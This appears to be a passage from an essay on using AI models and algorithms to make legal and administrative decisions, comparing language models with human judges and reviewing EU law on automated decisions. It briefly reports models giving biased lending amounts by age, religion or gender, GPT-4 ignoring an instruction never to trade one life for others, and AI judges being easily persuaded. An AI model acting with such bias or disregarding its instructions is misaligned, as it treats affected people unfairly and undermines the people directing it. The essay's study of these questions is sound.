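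Wang and colleagues suggest four alternatives. Two are to fix the flaws one at a time and to make the resource less scarce. Another is a lottery: a college could acknowledge that nobody can tell which applicants will do best, and choose at random among all who meet a minimum standard. The last is to return to simple published categories, perhaps informed by predictions. Wang and colleagues concede that a lottery may be unsuitable for setting bail, and that organised interest groups can get favoured categories into a published rule.

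### The case for the more accurate system

Errors also wrong people. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 80 of every 1,000 claims but hear appeals, while a system wrongly refuses 40 and allows no appeals. The officials leave fewer people without money they are owed only if appeals correct more than half of their errors. If appeals correct less than half, the better procedure leaves more people without money they may need for rent. An office could also use the system and hear appeals. If appeals corrected a quarter of the system's errors, 30 of every 1,000 claims would still be wrongly refused. The reviews would reduce the savings that developers advertise, but not the gain in accuracy.

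Human procedures are often inconsistent too. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study of parole hearings in which the share of favourable rulings fell steadily during each session and recovered after the judges' meal breaks, though critics have replied that the order of cases wasn't random. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, 123 retired judges and several language models passed sentence in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. A defendant has good reason to dislike a system in which the sentence depends on which judge hears the case.

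Eric Posner, a law professor who studies AI judges, argues in a lecture described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* that the reasons a model gives may not be the actual basis for its decision. But he also points to a gap between how human judges justify decisions in public and how they make them. A judge's written reasons are still useful, because a higher court can test them and lawyers can hold the next judge to them. If that is why reasons matter, an AI's written reasons might be useful too, provided that someone checks them and can reverse the result.

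Wang and colleagues accept that human judgment is noisy, costly, biased and often arbitrary. An explicit rule is also easier to inspect and change than a person's habits of mind. After researchers found the racial bias in Impact Pro, training it to predict a different label removed most of the bias in tests, and nobody has a comparable way to retrain thousands of doctors. But a court can inspect a system only if its owner allows it, and even experts can't fully understand COMPAS because its developer keeps its workings secret.

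Language models are less transparent than a simple formula, even if everyone can use them, and their consistency can hide bias. GlobeNewswire's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI’s Judgments of People* (2026) summarises a Hebrew University study of about 43,000 simulated decisions, such as how much to lend a small business owner. Some models gave different amounts to people who differed only in age, religion or gender, and these biases could be more systematic than human biases.

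Different models can also disagree sharply. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* asked several models whether to break a contract when doing so would be profitable. GPT-5 recommended it every time, Gemini Pro 71.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. They didn't disagree about the arithmetic, since all of them correctly calculated that breaking the contract became profitable at about $2,001. By contrast, *Generative Gap Filling* found that models agreed with each other on legal questions much more than people did. Models may agree more about what words mean than about whether to keep a promise. If so, a court that chose a model would also be choosing a view of contract law.

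### A language model hears an appeal

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated with OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The case was an appeal in a war crimes trial, based on a real one from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It had four versions, which varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent (earlier rulings on the same point).

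GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while the judges were swayed by sympathy and much less by precedent. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried to make the model act more like a judge, for instance by asking it to predict how a panel would rule or telling it to consider sympathy. They report that it sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The human figures are rough because they come from only 31 judges across four versions of the case.

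Their follow-up study, *Silicon Formalism*, asked which state's law applies after a car accident involving two states, a more ordinary question that 61 federal judges had answered. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* gives the results.

| Decision maker | Share of decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
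| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The judges' score of about 50% doesn't mean they were guessing, even though a coin flip between the two states would score about as well. A judge who always applied the law more generous to the victim would get the same score if that law was correct in half the cases. The question was also a technical one that judges often leave to their clerks, and stronger models have appeared since.

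In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) tested whether models can balance the law against justice in the particular case. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the two, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people.

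So these models' strictness depends partly on their instructions, and a court could get a lenient model by asking for one. It is harder to get a model that gives some weight to both strictness and leniency. Engel and colleagues found something similar with 41 moral dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The models were generally more willing than people to sacrifice one person to save several. GPT-4 essentially ignored an instruction never to trade one life for others. The newer o3-mini followed that instruction, but when told to balance the principle against saving more people, it would not.

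### Which judge is better?

GPT-4o followed precedent more faithfully than the human judges did, but Posner and Saran doubt that this is the right standard. They argue that most people wouldn't want law students on the bench, and that experienced judges know when following a rule would produce an injustice. On this view, the judges' weaker adherence to precedent is a strength. Posner also points out that models learn from published opinions, which leave out much of how judges decide.

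The comparison with students is suggestive but proves little. Students also differ from judges in knowledge, age and responsibility, so their strictness may have nothing to do with why they are unqualified. Being moved by a sympathetic defendant isn't necessarily mercy, which should depend on something that matters morally, such as remorse or hardship. A defendant can also seem sympathetic because of a good lawyer or a pleasant face. The accident study is even weaker support for judges' wisdom, because the judges departed from the law in almost half of their decisions yet, according to Computertrends, didn't favour the more sympathetic side.

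The judges may still have had good reasons for departing from the rule. Some of the legal tests in that study were flexible standards, which give judges discretion, so a departure from the most obvious reading need not be an error. Counting departures doesn't show whether they were justified or careless. To find out, researchers would have to ask judges for their reasons and have others assess those reasons without knowing who had won.

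Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, uses the idea of an AI judge to argue against textualists, who think judges should follow the words of the law and set morality aside. He argues that textualists really value predictability, and that an AI judge would be more predictable than any human court. Anyone who finds an AI judge dystopian must therefore want judges to use moral judgment. A textualist could reply that a judge's authority also comes from a lawful appointment, which the AI wouldn't have.

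### Would people accept a more accurate machine?

Engel and colleagues cite three studies from 2022 to 2024 as evidence that people prefer a human judge, and say that this holds even when people know the machine is more accurate. In one of the three, *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that Americans considered proceedings before a human judge fairer than those before an AI judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave decisions that people could understand. Part of what people want from a human judge is therefore a procedure that a machine could also provide.

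A hearing is risky if the machine is easily persuaded. One study found AI judges "very persuadable", according to The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026). A skilled advocate might then give a person an even greater advantage than in an ordinary court.

People's preference for human judges matters because courts depend on losers accepting the result. But it doesn't show that human judges are more legitimate, since people can be attached to an unfair institution, and the preference may fade as AI becomes familiar. In February 2026, after a trial judge described using AI in his work, US appeals judges endorsed a senator's warning that AI must not replace legal judgment, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026). In his lecture, Posner took a similar view of very close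 cases: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

Private arbitration may be different, because both sides can agree in advance to let an AI decide. The American Arbitration Association already offers such a service and promises faster, much cheaper decisions. Consent removes part of the objection, although an employee or customer may have had little choice about accepting an arbitration clause.

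### Standards that fit the role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton argue that an AI system should be aligned with standards suited to its social role, which the people it affects could agree on, rather than with people's preferences. Many alignment plans start from preferences and combine them when people disagree. But preferences are often incomplete and don't capture why people value things, and adding them up can override what individuals are owed.

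The proposal fits courts well, because a good judge doesn't decide cases by what the parties want or how the public would vote. An AI system that helped a judge would have to be impartial and disclose what it relied on, while one that helped a defendant could take the defendant's side. Engel and colleagues argue that in a democracy the law need not match majority opinion, but a legislature, rather than the designers of a language model, should decide where the two differ.

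One objection is that the people affected will disagree about the standards too, and a vote among them would bring back the problem of combining preferences. A defender can answer that people agree more easily on how a judge should behave than on everything they value. Courts with very different politics still require judges to hear both sides. Another objection is that roles can be unjust. Turning away Black neighbourhoods was once an accepted part of a bank lending officer's role, so people must be able to challenge the role itself. Standards can also conflict, as when a judge must be both consistent and merciful, and Katz and Zamir's results suggest that language models have handled that kind of conflict badly.

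Sometimes a role requires accurately predicting what people think. Judges often have to ask what a "reasonable person" would have done, for instance before an accident. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) reports that chatbots matched people's answers well in some areas but also showed worrying trends. For this part of a judge's work, better prediction would help meet the norm.

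### What EU law requires

EU law already protects several of these norms. Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let people ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can count as a solely automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In 2025 it ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used.

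The EU's AI Act treats systems that help courts interpret facts or apply the law as high-risk, which brings stricter duties. Its preamble says that a human must make the final decision. The stricter duties were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. It also proposed rewording Article 22.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned the use of AI to assess, based solely on profiling or personality traits, the risk that a person will commit a crime, however accurate the assessment is. The police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.
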